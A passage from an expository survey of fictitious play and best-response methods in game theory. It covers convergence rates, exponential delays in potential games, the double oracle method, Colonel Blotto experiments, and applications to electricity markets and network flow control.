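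The $t^{-1/2}$ rate was already known for games where each player has two options. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved it for versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of options arranged in a circle. Each option beats one neighbour and loses to the other, and the stakes can differ from pair to pair. Their result requires both players to start the same way, and it holds for any tie-breaking rule that both players use. Markakis and Santorinaios, whose step-size rule appears below, note that the conjecture remains open for random games.

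### Slow games without ties

Wang's ten-by-ten game refuted the remaining version of the conjecture. Nine of its options form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. The tenth only sets the initial scores, and both players choose it in the first round, when every option is tied. They never choose it again, and no later round has a tie.

While the players use one copy, every option in the next copy gains a little each round, and every option in the third copy loses. Eventually the next copy's scores overtake the current copy's, and play moves there. Wang chose the payments between copies so that, when play enters a copy, the differences between its scores match those at an early stage of an ordinary rock-paper-scissors run. In phase $k$, the players repeat roughly what they would do between rounds $36k^2$ and $144k^2$ of such a run.

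This reset keeps the players switching often. In plain rock-paper-scissors, the runs of one option grow to about $2\sqrt t$ rounds. In phase $k$ of Wang's game, they last between about $12k$ and $24k$ rounds. The first $k$ phases last about $36k^3$ rounds, so the runs are only of order $t^{1/3}$. More frequent switching raises the top score faster. Phase $k$ adds about $4k$ to it, for a total of about $2k^2$ after $k$ phases. The gap is therefore about $4k^2/(36k^3)=1/(9k)$, or $0.37\,t^{-1/3}$. Wang's simulation gives about $0.36\,t^{-1/3}$.

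*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extended this to every exponent $1/k$. For each whole number $k\ge2$, it constructs a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ options per player in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. As in Wang's game, the first move is fixed and every later best response is unique. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and enlarges the game in steps. Each step keeps the old table and adds $2k+3$ options. One of these ends a long stretch of the old run, and the others reset its relative scores for the next stretch. In the game with exponent $1/k$, the top score after $q$ phases is of order $q^{k-1}$ and the number of rounds is of order $q^k$, so their ratio is of order $1/q$, or $t^{-1/k}$.

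The games are small, with 11 options giving a rate of $t^{-1/3}$, 20 giving $t^{-1/4}$ and 76 giving $t^{-1/8}$. A separate construction gives $t^{-1/3}$ with seven options. The three researchers developed the family with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in the proof language Lean. The theorem implies that no single rate $t^{-c}$ with $c > 0$ bounds the gap in all finite zero-sum games, even without ties. The Robinson-Shapiro bound for 76 options is the slower $t^{-1/150}$, and nobody knows how much closer to it a game without later ties can come.

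### What carries over to continuous decisions

The slow examples carry over, as Shapley's game does, to games in which players divide a budget among the options instead of choosing one. After the prescribed first move every best response is unique, so averaged-decision play follows the same run as in the finite game. These games satisfy the conditions of Hofbauer and Sorin's theorem, so no rate $t^{-\gamma}$ with a fixed $\gamma>0$ holds for all the games the theorem covers. In continuous time, however, the gap always falls at least as fast as $1/t$.

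The upper bounds extend only partly to continuous decisions, because they depend on the number of options. If the payoff is linear in each decision and the feasible sets have finitely many corners, we can treat the corners as the options and apply the Robinson-Shapiro bound, provided players choose corners when they are indifferent. But Elbassioni and colleagues point out that a set described by a few constraints can have exponentially many corners. If each player chooses ten numbers between 0 and 1, each player has 1,024 corners, and the exponent in the bound falls to 1/2,046. A disc has infinitely many corners in this sense, so the bound gives no rate of convergence.

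Curved payoffs allow a much better bound. Suppose the payoff is smooth, with slopes that change at a limited rate, and each player's own payoff curves downward at no less than some fixed rate. Best responses are then unique and change smoothly, so the exploitability $V$ has no kinks. In continuous time $V$ falls at a rate of at least $V$, and in a discrete round the curvature of $V$ adds an error proportional to the square of the step:

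$$V_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac1{t+1}\Big)V_t+\frac{C}{(t+1)^2}.$$

Multiplying by $t+1$ and summing over the rounds gives $V_t\le(V_1+C\ln t)/t$, so exploitability shrinks almost as fast as $1/t$ in any number of dimensions, though the constant $C$ depends on the game. In finite games $V$ has a kink wherever a best response switches, and the examples of slow convergence rely on these kinks. In the smooth game $U=xy-\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2$, with $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, the best responses are $y$ and $-x$, and the distance from equilibrium shrinks as $1/t$.

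### Exponential delays in potential games

Fictitious play can need far more rounds in games with a common potential. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* constructs two-player games in which both players receive the same payoff. The table shows the payoffs when each player has six options, and empty cells are zeros.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C | Column D | Column E | Column F |
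|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | | | | | 3 |
| Row 2 | | 6 | | | 7 | |
| Row 3 | | | 10 | 11 | | |
| Row 4 | | | 9 | | 8 | |
| Row 5 | | 5 | | | | 4 |
| Row 6 | 1 | | | | | |

Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column. The positive numbers spiral from the 1 in the lower left corner to the 11 near the centre, which is the only equilibrium. At each number before 11, exactly one player can gain by moving, and that move leads to the next number.

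A player who best-responds to the record of past play is slow to move to the next number. That number earns only 1 more per round than the current one and must make up a lead equal to almost everything the current one has earned so far. If the players start at 1, reply simultaneously and keep their current number when there is a tie, they spend 1 round at 1, 2 rounds at 2, then 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds at the next four numbers, and over 4 million rounds at 10. They first reach 11 after about 4.7 million rounds, whereas sequential best response reaches it in ten moves.

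For $n$ options, the delay is at least of order $4^n\big((n/2-2)!\big)^4$ rounds, regardless of how the players break ties. For 20 options, this is about $3\times10^{30}$. The bound also applies to averaged-decision play when players choose probabilities, because the payoff is still linear in each decision.

With more players, fictitious play can converge very slowly even if each player has only two options. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) represent each combination of $n$ players' choices as a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube. They use a known path along the edges that visits a fixed share of all $2^n$ corners and never passes next to a corner it visited earlier, except the one just before. All players receive the same payoff, which is the corner's position on the path, or zero off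 the path. Only one player at a time can gain by switching, and fictitious play has to follow the whole path, which takes at least $(C2^n)!$ rounds for some constant $C$. They also prove exponential delays for two players who use smoothed replies.

These results are consistent with the exponential rate proved for continuous-time play by Swenson and Kar (2017). *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* shows that in almost every finite potential game, and from almost every start, the distance to equilibrium is at most $ce^{-s}$ at time $s$. But $s$ corresponds to the logarithm of the number of rounds $t$, so $e^{-s}$ corresponds to $1/t$, and the 4.7 million rounds of the six-by-six game correspond to only about 15 units of time. The constant $c$ depends on the game and the start, so a long delay before convergence makes $c$ larger without changing the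 rate. In discrete rounds, the averages also converge at rate $1/t$ once the players have settled on the equilibrium, because the earlier rounds become an ever smaller share of the average.

For continuous decisions, the earlier convergence proof for averaged replies in potential games shows that the sum of the exploitability $E(\bar x^t)$ divided by $t+1$, over all rounds, is at most some constant $C$. Since $1/(t+1)$ adds up to about $\ln T$ over $T$ rounds, at least one of those rounds has exploitability at most about $C/\ln T$. It therefore takes about $e^{C/\varepsilon}$ rounds to guarantee that at least one has exploitability at most $\varepsilon$.

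### Frank-Wolfe and the choice of step

Averaged-decision play is closely related to the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard optimization method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. To minimize a smooth function over a convex set, the method finds the feasible point that minimizes the function's linear approximation at the current point, then moves part of the way there. It needs no projection, because any point on a line between two feasible points is feasible. *Frank-Wolfe Algorithms for Saddle Point Problems* (2016) applies the same step to both players of a zero-sum game at once.

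If the payoff is linear in each player's own decision, Frank-Wolfe's linear approximation is exact, so the method moves toward a best response. With a step of $1/(t+1)$, it is then the same as fictitious play. If the payoff is curved, the two differ. In the firms' game, Frank-Wolfe would move a firm toward 0 or 60, the ends of its range, while fictitious play would move it toward its best response.

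Frank-Wolfe's usual step is $2/(t+2)$, which gives recent decisions more weight. With best responses in the firms' game, this step makes the differences between firms shrink as $1/t$, so each extra digit of accuracy takes 10 times as many rounds instead of 100 times as many. It also removes the logarithm from the bound for curved zero-sum games. With three firms, a fixed step of 0.8 converges even faster, multiplying the errors by 0.6 in each round. But a fixed step can leave play circling the equilibrium, as in the game $U=xy$.

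In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) find both players' best responses in each round and then choose the common step that makes the gap as small as possible. This fully greedy rule can get stuck in rock-paper-scissors. If both players start with rock, the best response is paper and the best step is ⅔, which leaves each with ⅓ rock and ⅔ paper. Paper and scissors are now equally good responses. If both players choose paper again, every positive step raises the gap, so the rule chooses a step of zero and stays there. Rounding errors kept the method from getting stuck in the first runs, which led Markakis and Santorinaios to require a step of at least a small number $\delta$.

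For this "almost greedy" rule, Markakis and Santorinaios state a rate of order $1/(\kappa T)$ after $T$ rounds, until the gap reaches a floor of order $\sqrt{\delta/\kappa}$. They define $\kappa$ as the highest value of the ratio of a best response's lead over the next-best option to the gap. But the proof needs a lower bound on this ratio, which can come arbitrarily close to zero where a best response is about to change. The argument therefore works only for runs in which the ratio stays above some positive level, and they do not show when that happens.

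The experiments support a $1/T$ rate. The gap fell roughly as $n/T$ in random games with 50 and 500 options per player. In a game with 50 options, the almost greedy rule reached a gap of $10^{-4}$ in just over 4 seconds, while ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds. In rock-paper-scissors with $\delta=10^{-4}$, the gap levelled off slightly below 0.01, as expected from the floor. Using the rule requires someone who can see both players' records and calculate the gap, and the theorem concerns finite games. The search for the step would also be easy with continuous concave-convex payoffs, because the gap has a single valley along any line.

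Lazarsfeld and colleagues change the reply rather than the step. Each player maximizes total payoff against past play minus a fixed quadratic penalty, which spreads the reply over several options. If the penalty is small enough, the gap in the circular versions of rock-paper-scissors still shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$ from almost every start that is the same for both players.

### Random replies over convex sets

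Randomizing the replies gives a general bound without the tiny exponents. In 1995 Michael Grigoriadis and Leonid Khachiyan let each player of a finite zero-sum game draw an option at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. If the players have $m$ and $n$ options and payments lie between −1 and 1, the gap falls to $\varepsilon$ with high probability after on the order of $\ln(m+n)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore quadruples the bound, as in Karlin's conjecture, and the bound grows only logarithmically with the total number of options.

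Elbassioni and colleagues extend this to continuous decisions. Their players choose from bounded convex sets of dimensions $m$ and $n$, and the payoff is convex in one decision and concave in the other. In each round the method draws two random points, one from each set, from distributions that can be sampled efficiently. The expected number of rounds to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{\rho^2(m+n)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac R\varepsilon ,$$

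where $\rho$ is the largest absolute payoff and $R$ limits how large, small or thin the sets can be. The bound depends on the number of dimensions and not on the number of corners, so for two players who each choose ten numbers, $m+n$ is 20.

Each round takes a lot of computation, however. The method needs only a way to test whether a given point is feasible, but drawing the random points takes so many tests that the total grows as $(m+n)^6$. Elbassioni and colleagues show that the method is still faster than the ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for convex problems, when the payoffs are small and a fixed, moderate accuracy is enough. For high accuracy the ellipsoid method is faster, because its running time grows only with a power of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

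## Numerical tests against other methods

Researchers designed the games behind the slowest convergence bounds to make fictitious play converge slowly, and it may converge much faster in a game that someone wants to solve. Numerical tests can measure its speed, but each test covers only one game and one starting point.

### The double oracle method

Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, compared distributional fictitious play with the *double oracle* method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum devised in 2003 for finite games. Each player keeps a list of one or more decisions. In every round, the method solves the small game in which players may use only the decisions on their lists, using a linear program if the game is two-player and zero-sum. Each player then searches the whole feasible set for a best response to the other's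 mixed strategy in the small game and adds it to the list. The method stops when the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the value of the game, which equals exploitability, falls below a chosen tolerance.

Fictitious play and the double oracle method both add one reply per player per round, but fictitious play gives every past decision the same weight. The double oracle method recalculates all the weights each round, so it can drop a bad early decision immediately.

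In one of the two test games where each player chooses a single number, both numbers lie between −1 and 1 and player 1 receives $5xy-2x^2-2xy^2-y$. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses 0.2, player 2 chooses 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 otherwise, and the value is −0.48. Averaged-decision play cannot solve this game because no pair of fixed decisions is an equilibrium. The table shows the gap when both players start at 1 and compute exact best responses. In fictitious play, both players respond simultaneously to all of their opponent's past decisions.

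| Round | Gap, double oracle | Gap, fictitious play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.13 | 8.13 |
| 2 | 11.38 | 7.19 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 5.14 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 4.19 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 2.27 |
| 20 | – | 1.16 |

In the small game, player 1 mixes between two numbers, one on either side of 0.2, from round 3 on. The best response is their midpoint, which then replaces one of them. The distance between the numbers therefore halves every round, and the gap, which is half the square of that distance, falls to a quarter of its previous value. In fictitious play, player 1's early choices of 1, 0.75 and −1 stay in the record and lose influence only as the record grows.

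Adam and colleagues started from random decisions, and their plots also show fictitious play approaching −0.48 much more slowly. They searched for best responses only on an evenly spaced grid, but this causes little error in the gap in this game. With a spacing of 0.02, the error would be at most 0.0002 for player 1 and zero for player 2, whose best responses are the end points of the grid.

Their other game has the payoff $-\cos^2((x-0.1)y)-x\sin(3x+y)$, with $x$ from −2.25 to 2.5 and $y$ from −2.5 to 1.75. The double oracle method again converged quickly, to a mixed strategy in which player 1 randomizes among four numbers. In fictitious play, the distribution of player 1's past choices looked smooth, with peaks at those four numbers. If the four-number strategy is player 1's only optimal one, Danskin's theorem implies that the peaks keep narrowing as the run gets longer.

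Adam and colleagues prove that the double oracle method reaches any positive tolerance in finitely many rounds if the payoff is continuous and the feasible sets are compact. The gap can rise along the way, as in round 2 of the table. If the method runs forever with a tolerance of zero, every limit point of its mixed strategies is an equilibrium, but the strategies may keep jumping between equally good alternatives. Adam and colleagues give no bound on the number of rounds and leave the speed as an open problem. The evidence for the method's advantage over fictitious play therefore comes from the games people have tried, and in the two games here each player chooses only one number.

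### Two versions of Colonel Blotto

Adam and colleagues also tested the double oracle method on a Colonel Blotto game. Each player divides one unit of force among several battlefields, and a player's payoff on each battlefield rises linearly from −1 to 1 as their lead there goes from $-c$ to $c$. With this payoff, a best response is the solution of a mixed-integer linear program. They report results only for the double oracle method, with no comparison to fictitious play.

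With three equally valuable battlefields and $c=\tfrac1{32}$, the method converged much faster when the starting lists contained the three allocations that put everything on one battlefield than when they contained a random allocation. A best response to $(y_1,y_2,y_3)$ is $(y_1+c,\,y_2+c,\,y_3-2c)$, which wins two battlefields with as few resources as possible and gives up the third. Starting from the three single-battlefield allocations, the best responses therefore stay on a grid with spacing $c$, where the method found an equilibrium. A random start puts the best responses off this grid.

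When the players started with the whole grid on their lists, the first small game already gave an equilibrium. This shows how good the starting lists were, not how fast the method is. The grid has 153 points for $c=\tfrac1{16}$ and 561 for $c=\tfrac1{32}$. The tests also included ten battlefields, for which a grid with spacing $\tfrac1{16}$ would have about two million points.

Ganzfried (2020), in *Algorithm for Computing Approximate Nash equilibrium in Continuous Games*, applied distributional fictitious play with simultaneous updating to a harder version. His program stores each mixed strategy as a list of past decisions. He calls this "redundant" fictitious play because in a finite game the program could store just one probability per option.

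In his game, player 1 has 10 units of force and player 2 has 7. The three battlefields are worth 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, in one of three possible orders. Only player 2 knows the order, so player 2 can choose a different allocation for each order. Player 1 wins a battlefield by committing at least 0.0001 more force than player 2, and player 2 wins it by committing at least as much as player 1. If player 1 leads by less than 0.0001, neither player wins it.

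Both players' best responses are mixed-integer linear programs that grow with the number of past rounds. Player 1's program has one binary variable for each combination of past round, order and battlefield, or 45,000 by round 5,000. Player 2 solves three smaller programs, one for each order. Ganzfried ran 5,000 rounds on a laptop in just under seven hours, and the last 2,500 took about four times as long as the first 2,500.

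After 5,000 rounds, player 1 could gain 0.0307 by switching to a best response and player 2 could gain 0.0292, in a game whose payoffs run from −1 to 1. Exploitability, the sum of the two gains, was about 0.06. The larger gain first fell below 0.05 in round 1,400, after 29 minutes. It did not fall steadily, and its lowest value in the first 5,000 rounds was 0.0259, in round 4,480. By round 10,000 it was 0.021, a factor of 2.4 below its value in round 1,400. A rate of $1/\sqrt t$ would give a factor of 2.7. Player 1's expected payoff was about −0.11, so the extra force did not make up for not knowing the order.

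No theorem guaranteed that fictitious play would converge in this game. Ganzfried writes that the convergence result for finite zero-sum games does not extend to continuous games. Danskin had extended it to continuous payoffs, but the payoffs here jump when a battlefield changes hands, so Danskin's theorem does not apply and the game might not have an equilibrium. The evidence for convergence is the measured exploitability, which is fairly reliable because the solver searches each feasible set globally and its tolerance of one millionth is far below the lead of 0.0001 that player 1 needs. Ganzfried ran no other method on this game, so the test does not show how fictitious play compares with alternatives. He suggests replying to a random sample of past decisions to stop the programs from growing, but did not test this.

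### Small games with more players

*Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) extends the double oracle method to games with any number of players, whose payoffs need not add up to zero. The steps are the same, except that the small game needs a solver for general finite games. Like the double oracle method, it stops after finitely many rounds for any positive tolerance, at a point where no player can gain more than the tolerance by changing strategy alone.

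This covers games in which fictitious play cycles, such as Shapley's game with continuous decisions. Suppose each player starts with one corner of the triangle and the best-response solver always returns corners. Every round that does not end the run adds at least one of the four missing corners, so the fifth small game at the latest contains all six. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses each corner with probability one third. The small games can themselves be difficult to solve, since finding even an approximate equilibrium of a general finite game can be very hard. Kroupa and Votroubek found that the standard solvers they used sometimes gave no answer or did not terminate.

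Their tests did not include fictitious play, although it converges in theory in some of the games they used, such as zero-sum networks whose links are random 20-by-20 payoff tables. Across 100 such networks, their method took an average of 17.7 rounds and 0.29 seconds to bring every player's possible gain from changing strategy alone below 0.01. In 100 zero-sum networks of five players, who each chose a number from −1 to 1 and had random polynomial payoffs of degree four, it needed about five rounds and 0.78 seconds.

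In random polynomial games that were not zero-sum, the running time hardly depended on the number of players, because the equilibria used few decisions. Kroupa and Votroubek conclude that harder random games are needed to test how well the method scales.

One of the games has three players, each linked to the other two. The method returned −0.06 for player 1, a mixture of 0.35 and 0.36 for player 2, and a mixture of 1 and −1 for player 3. Player 2's payoff is concave in player 2's own decision, so player 2 has only one best response, about 0.352 by the equilibrium conditions. The mixture of two neighbouring numbers is therefore a sign that the answer is approximate. Player 3's payoff is convex in player 3's own decision, so player 3 has to randomize between the two ends.

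For two of their games, Kroupa and Votroubek searched for best responses with only a local solver, but we can check their answers by hand. In a game where two players choose angles, each player's payoff is a single wave in that player's own angle, and the reported angles of 1.41 and −0.33 are at the peaks. In a game with five battlefields, the player with more force on a battlefield gains the square of the lead and the other player loses the same amount. In the reported answer, each player puts everything on one battlefield. A player who deviates by putting a force of $a$ on the opponent's battlefield and spreading the remaining $1-a$ over the others loses $(1-a)^2$ on the first and gains at most $(1-a)^2$ on the rest. Both answers are therefore equilibria.

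### Taking turns under coupled constraints

Nie and colleagues tested regularized best response on random games with two to four players, who each chose two to four numbers and had polynomial payoffs of degree two to four. These games generally have no potential, so the theorems of Facchinei and colleagues do not guarantee convergence. For each combination of sizes and degree, Nie and colleagues generated 100 games under each of two shared constraints. One required all the players' numbers to be non-negative and add up to 1, and the other required the sum of their squares to be at most 1.

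Each run had up to 200 rounds and an initial penalty weight of 0.1 that shrank during the run. A run succeeded if it reached a point where no player could gain more than one millionth. These gains were computed by solving each player's problem with a method that can usually certify a global optimum, so a success is strong evidence of an equilibrium. The success rate ranged from 83 to 100 per cent and averaged about 94. It was about 95 per cent for payoffs of degree two or three and 89 per cent for degree four. Average running times were between 9 and 99 seconds.

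Half of these games are a weak test of how shared constraints affect the method. When all the numbers must add up to exactly 1 and players take turns, no player can change the total of their own numbers, because the others' numbers are fixed during that turn. Every player's feasible set therefore stays the same throughout the run. The feasible sets do change in the games with the sum of squares, and the method solved about as many of those. Some failures may have occurred because the game had no equilibrium in fixed decisions, which is possible in random games whose payoffs are not concave.

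Nie and colleagues also ran the method on 15 standard test problems collected by Facchinei and Kanzow and report solving 14. Three of the runs used all 200 rounds, and two of those ended with possible gains of 1.3 and 2.9 millionths, which would have counted as failures in the random games. Nie and colleagues chose different initial penalty weights for these three problems, from 0.0001 to 0.5. The method did not converge on the remaining problem from the standard starting point or any of 100 random ones.

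In another of their examples, ten internet users share a buffer of size 1. The method reached an output of 0.09 for each user after 47 rounds and about 62 seconds. A hand calculation gives the same value. If user $i$'s output is $x_i$ and the total is $S$, the user's payoff is $x_i/S-x_i$. Its slope in $x_i$ is zero when $S-x_i=S^2$, which gives $x_i=0.09$ when all ten outputs are equal. The total is then 0.9, so the buffer limit does not bind.

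The penalty can make play converge where it would otherwise cycle. In a three-player game where every point with three equal numbers is an equilibrium, plain turn-taking from $(0,1,2)$ cycled through six points. With a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, all three numbers were about 1.43 after 300 rounds, and with a weight of 0.05 they were about 1.45. As in the capped firms' game, the weight affects which equilibrium the players reach.

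### A harder set of games

Choi, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Quasi-Linear Constraints*, report far more failures for the same method. They ran it on seven two-player games from three starting points, with all coordinates equal to 0, 0.1 or 1. It converged within 300 rounds in 5 of the 21 runs.

| Game | Runs that converged | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feasible sets, seven and five numbers | 3 of 3 | 18 to 28 seconds |
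| Pollution control by two countries | 1 of 3 | 13 seconds |
| Shared constraints, four numbers each | 1 of 3 | 119 seconds |
| The other four games | 0 of 12 | – |

The other 16 runs stopped because a player had no feasible decision, not because they reached the 300-round limit. The method solved only one game from every start, and in that game neither player's feasible set depends on the other's decision. In the game with shared constraints, the two failed starts must have violated the constraints, because taking turns from a feasible start cannot leave a player without a feasible decision.

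One run that Choi and colleagues report as a failure could have succeeded in one round with a different tie-breaking rule. Player 1 chooses four non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1, and player 2 chooses two. From a start at zero, player 1 can set either the first or the fourth number to 1 and the rest to 0. These two replies are equally good and have the same penalty. If player 1 sets the first number to 1, player 2's constraints have no solution. If player 1 sets the fourth to 1, player 2's reply of about $(0.84,0.06)$ completes the game's only equilibrium, and play stops.

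Choi and colleagues compared the method with their own. For constraints that are linear in a player's own variables, their method lists the small sets of constraints that could have nonzero multipliers at an equilibrium and solves polynomial problems for each set. If there are finitely many candidate points, it can find every equilibrium or prove that none exists. It found an equilibrium in all seven games, taking between 4 and 152 seconds to find the first one. But the number of sets grows quickly, reaching 1,225 in one of the two-player games with three variables per player. The games also have many constraints. Their method is designed for such games, and turn-taking gets stuck most easily in them.

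The difference between 94 and 24 per cent is therefore mostly due to the games and the starting points. The random games had a single shared constraint, while most games in the later test had several constraints that the players did not share, and the starting points were not always feasible. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the method would succeed on a new problem.

On the game with shared constraints, Choi and colleagues tried two other kinds of method from the same three starting points. A solver for the variational inequality took about 0.1 seconds from each start but never reached an equilibrium. A variational inequality depends only on the slopes of the payoffs, and player 2's payoff is not concave, so a point can satisfy the inequality even when player 2 could gain by making a large move. ADMM, an alternating method that adjusts multipliers on the constraints, failed from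 all three starts because it could not solve some player's problem along the way. It did find an equilibrium when every number started at −1. Sequential best response, which searched globally for each reply, took 119 seconds starting from zero but found an equilibrium.

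## Use in market, network and control models

Unlike the players in a test problem, a power company has no formula for its payoff, because the price it earns depends on how a market operator matches all the companies' offers with demand. Each company's problem therefore contains a second optimization problem, and finding even one best response can be hard.

### Electricity markets

Modellers have each firm choose its bids, output or investments subject to constraints that describe how the operator and the smaller firms will respond. They then solve the firms' problems in turn, holding the other firms' decisions fixed, and repeat until the decisions stop changing. This method, called *diagonalization*, is normally sequential best response. The market's response adds either-or conditions, such as "a plant runs at full capacity or the price is no higher than its cost". These make the feasible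 sets non-convex, so the convergence proofs for convex problems do not apply.

*Modelling an electricity market oligopoly with a competitive fringe and generation investments* (Devine and Siddiqui, 2020) represents the Irish power system of 2025 with four firms. Two large firms can move the price, and two small ones take it as given. Each firm chooses how much new capacity to build and how much to generate, within its old and new capacity, in each of five periods that stand for a year. The small firms' best responses form part of each large firm's constraints. The two large firms took turns updating their decisions in 2,000 runs from random starting points, after a preliminary optimization meant to improve those points. A run succeeded if, within 100 rounds, the decisions changed by no more than 0.001 in total from one round to the next.

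Only 72 runs, or 3.6 per cent, succeeded. In the others, either the preliminary optimization failed or the decisions were still changing after 100 rounds. Devine and Siddiqui do not separate the two causes, so 3.6 per cent is not the success rate of turn-taking alone. The order of play mattered. Firm 1 moved first in half of the runs, and 62 of those succeeded, compared with 10 of the runs in which firm 2 moved first. The preliminary optimization treats the two firms alike, so most of this difference probably comes from the turn-taking.

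The order also affected each firm's profit. In all ten successful runs that firm 2 started, firm 1 earned far less than it would under perfect competition and firm 2 earned far more. Across the 72 runs, firm 1's profit ranged from zero to €12.98 million and firm 2's from €50,000 to €6.8 million. Prices varied much less. The same five prices appeared in 59 of the 72 runs, and consumers always paid between 0.9 and 2.1 per cent more than under perfect competition.

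The threat of new competitors explains this pattern. If prices in the two busiest periods rose any further, the small firms would profit from building plants, so the large firms hold prices at that level. Firm 1 even runs one plant at a loss in another period for the same reason. At these prices either large firm can supply the power, so the two can divide the sales in many ways, as could the two firms that shared a cap on total output. The model therefore supports conclusions about prices much better than conclusions about which firm profits.

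### Checking a run that has settled

If a full round of undamped replies changes nothing, and every reply is a global optimum, then the decisions are an equilibrium of the model. The second condition was not guaranteed in Devine and Siddiqui's runs, because their solver, DICOPT, guarantees a global optimum only for convex problems. A large firm's profit is not concave, because it contains the product of the firm's own output and the small firms' output. Some of the 72 settled runs may therefore have stopped where a firm could still gain by making a large change. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) notes that diagonalization in general may find only a local equilibrium when it uses a local solver.

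One remedy is to simplify the decisions until an exhaustive search takes little computation. *A fundamental Game Theoretic model and approximate global Nash Equilibria computation* (2022), on European spot power markets, reduces each player's strategy to a single number in a bounded range. A grid search can then scan the whole range for the best response, whether players reply in turn or simultaneously.

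Another remedy is to test candidate equilibria separately at the end. *Strategic Pricing in Electricity Markets with Pollution Constraints* (2026) obtains candidates with a different kind of solver, started from many combinations of bids. It then solves each firm's best-response problem and accepts a candidate only if no firm can gain more than a small tolerance by deviating. This is the exploitability test, applied to one player at a time. The best-response solver, KNITRO, normally searches for local optima, so the test can still accept a false equilibrium.

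Many studies instead stop when the last change is small. In *Bidding strategies for energy storage players in 100% renewable electricity market* (2025), each storage firm decides how much to charge and discharge at every time step. All firms start by doing nothing, then respond to the others' decisions from the previous round. The run ends when the largest change in any decision and the largest relative change in any profit both fall below preset tolerances. Checking both is sensible because sales can keep shifting between firms while their profits hardly change.

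A small change in players' decisions is weaker evidence of convergence when they move only part of the way to their best responses. In *CorleoneGame* (2026), a software library of games that model biological processes, players take turns and move between 15 and 100 per cent of the way, depending on the game. At 15 per cent, a player who moves by 0.001 is still about 0.006 from the best response. In the library's game about mitochondria, the replies drift along a continuous family of generalized equilibria when the constraints are tight, but not when they are looser.

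### Runs that never settle

Most market models limit the number of rounds and report failure if they reach the limit. *Generation Expansion Equilibria with Predictive Dispatch Model* (2024) does this in a model where power companies choose how much capacity to install in each region. *Strategic Bidding and Equilibria in Coupled Gas and Electricity Markets* (2016) also does this, and runs one diagonalization for the electricity producers and another for the gas producers inside a larger loop.

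An equilibrium may exist despite such a failure. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) gives an example in which two players divide budgets of 70 and 1 between two options. The game has exactly one equilibrium, in which player 1 puts about 48.4 on the first option. When the players take turns with exact best responses, they can alternate forever between two other pairs of decisions. In the paper's simulations, this happened from every start in which player 1 put a different amount on the first option than in the equilibrium.

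Another game can produce a similar cycle because it has no equilibrium. Suppose generators A and B and a consumer sit at the corners of a triangular power network. Producing $q$ costs A $2q+0.1q^2$ and costs B $q+0.1q^2$, and the consumer values the $d$-th unit at $4-0.1d$. Each generator bids the linear coefficient of its cost and may misreport it. The operator then chooses the outputs that maximize surplus according to the bids, and pays each generator a unit price equal to its marginal cost as bid. The line between the generators has limited capacity, so their outputs can differ by at most 3.6.

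If B bids below about 1.90, A's best response is to bid high, because the weak line forces the operator to buy some power from A anyway. As B's bid passes that point, A's best response drops from 3.14 to 2.26, because A then does better to undercut. B's best response to any bid by A between 2.2 and 3.64 is to bid 0.72 less, the gap at which the line is just full. The two response curves never meet. When the generators take turns, starting from truthful bids, they soon reach a cycle in which A bids 3.28, B bids 2.56, A bids 2.30, B bids 1.58 and A returns to 3.28.

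Someone who sees only the bids cannot tell these two cases apart. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* suggests looking for a mixed-strategy equilibrium when no other exists, and says that a mixed one always exists. One does exist for A and B, because their profits are continuous and we can limit their bids to a bounded range. But one may not exist when payoffs jump or when players' feasible sets depend on each other's decisions.

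### Flow control in communication networks

Facchinei and colleagues apply their method to users who send data through a network. Each user chooses one number, the flow along a fixed path of links, up to a personal limit. The total flow on each link cannot exceed the link's capacity, and this constraint binds everyone who uses the link. For every link on the path, a user pays a price that rises with the total traffic there. In return, the user receives a reward that grows more and more slowly with their own flow. Typical choices are

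$$\text{price of a link}=\frac{b}{\varepsilon+c-T},\qquad \text{reward}=a\log(1+x),$$

where $T$ is the traffic on the link, $c$ its capacity and $x$ the user's flow.

The game has a potential, which is the sum of all rewards minus the price of every link, counted once per link. The potential is concave, so a central computer could maximize it, but on a network like the internet this would require too much coordination between self-interested users. If the users instead take turns updating their decisions, with a penalty on large changes, the theorem on regularized best response guarantees that every limit point is an equilibrium. Facchinei and colleagues did not simulate this model, so the proof is the only evidence for this result.

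Whether the order of play matters can depend on $\varepsilon$. Suppose two users share one link with capacity 10, with $a=10$ and $b=1$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the marginal price is 100 when the link is full, while the marginal reward never exceeds 10. The link therefore never fills, and the only equilibrium is about 4.67 each. If the users take turns from zero without a penalty, their flows after one round are 9.10 and 0.60, and near the equilibrium the gap between them shrinks by about 12 per cent per round. With $\varepsilon=2$, the marginal price at full capacity is only 0.25. The first user then fills the link, the second sends nothing, and play stops, although every other split of the capacity is also an equilibrium.

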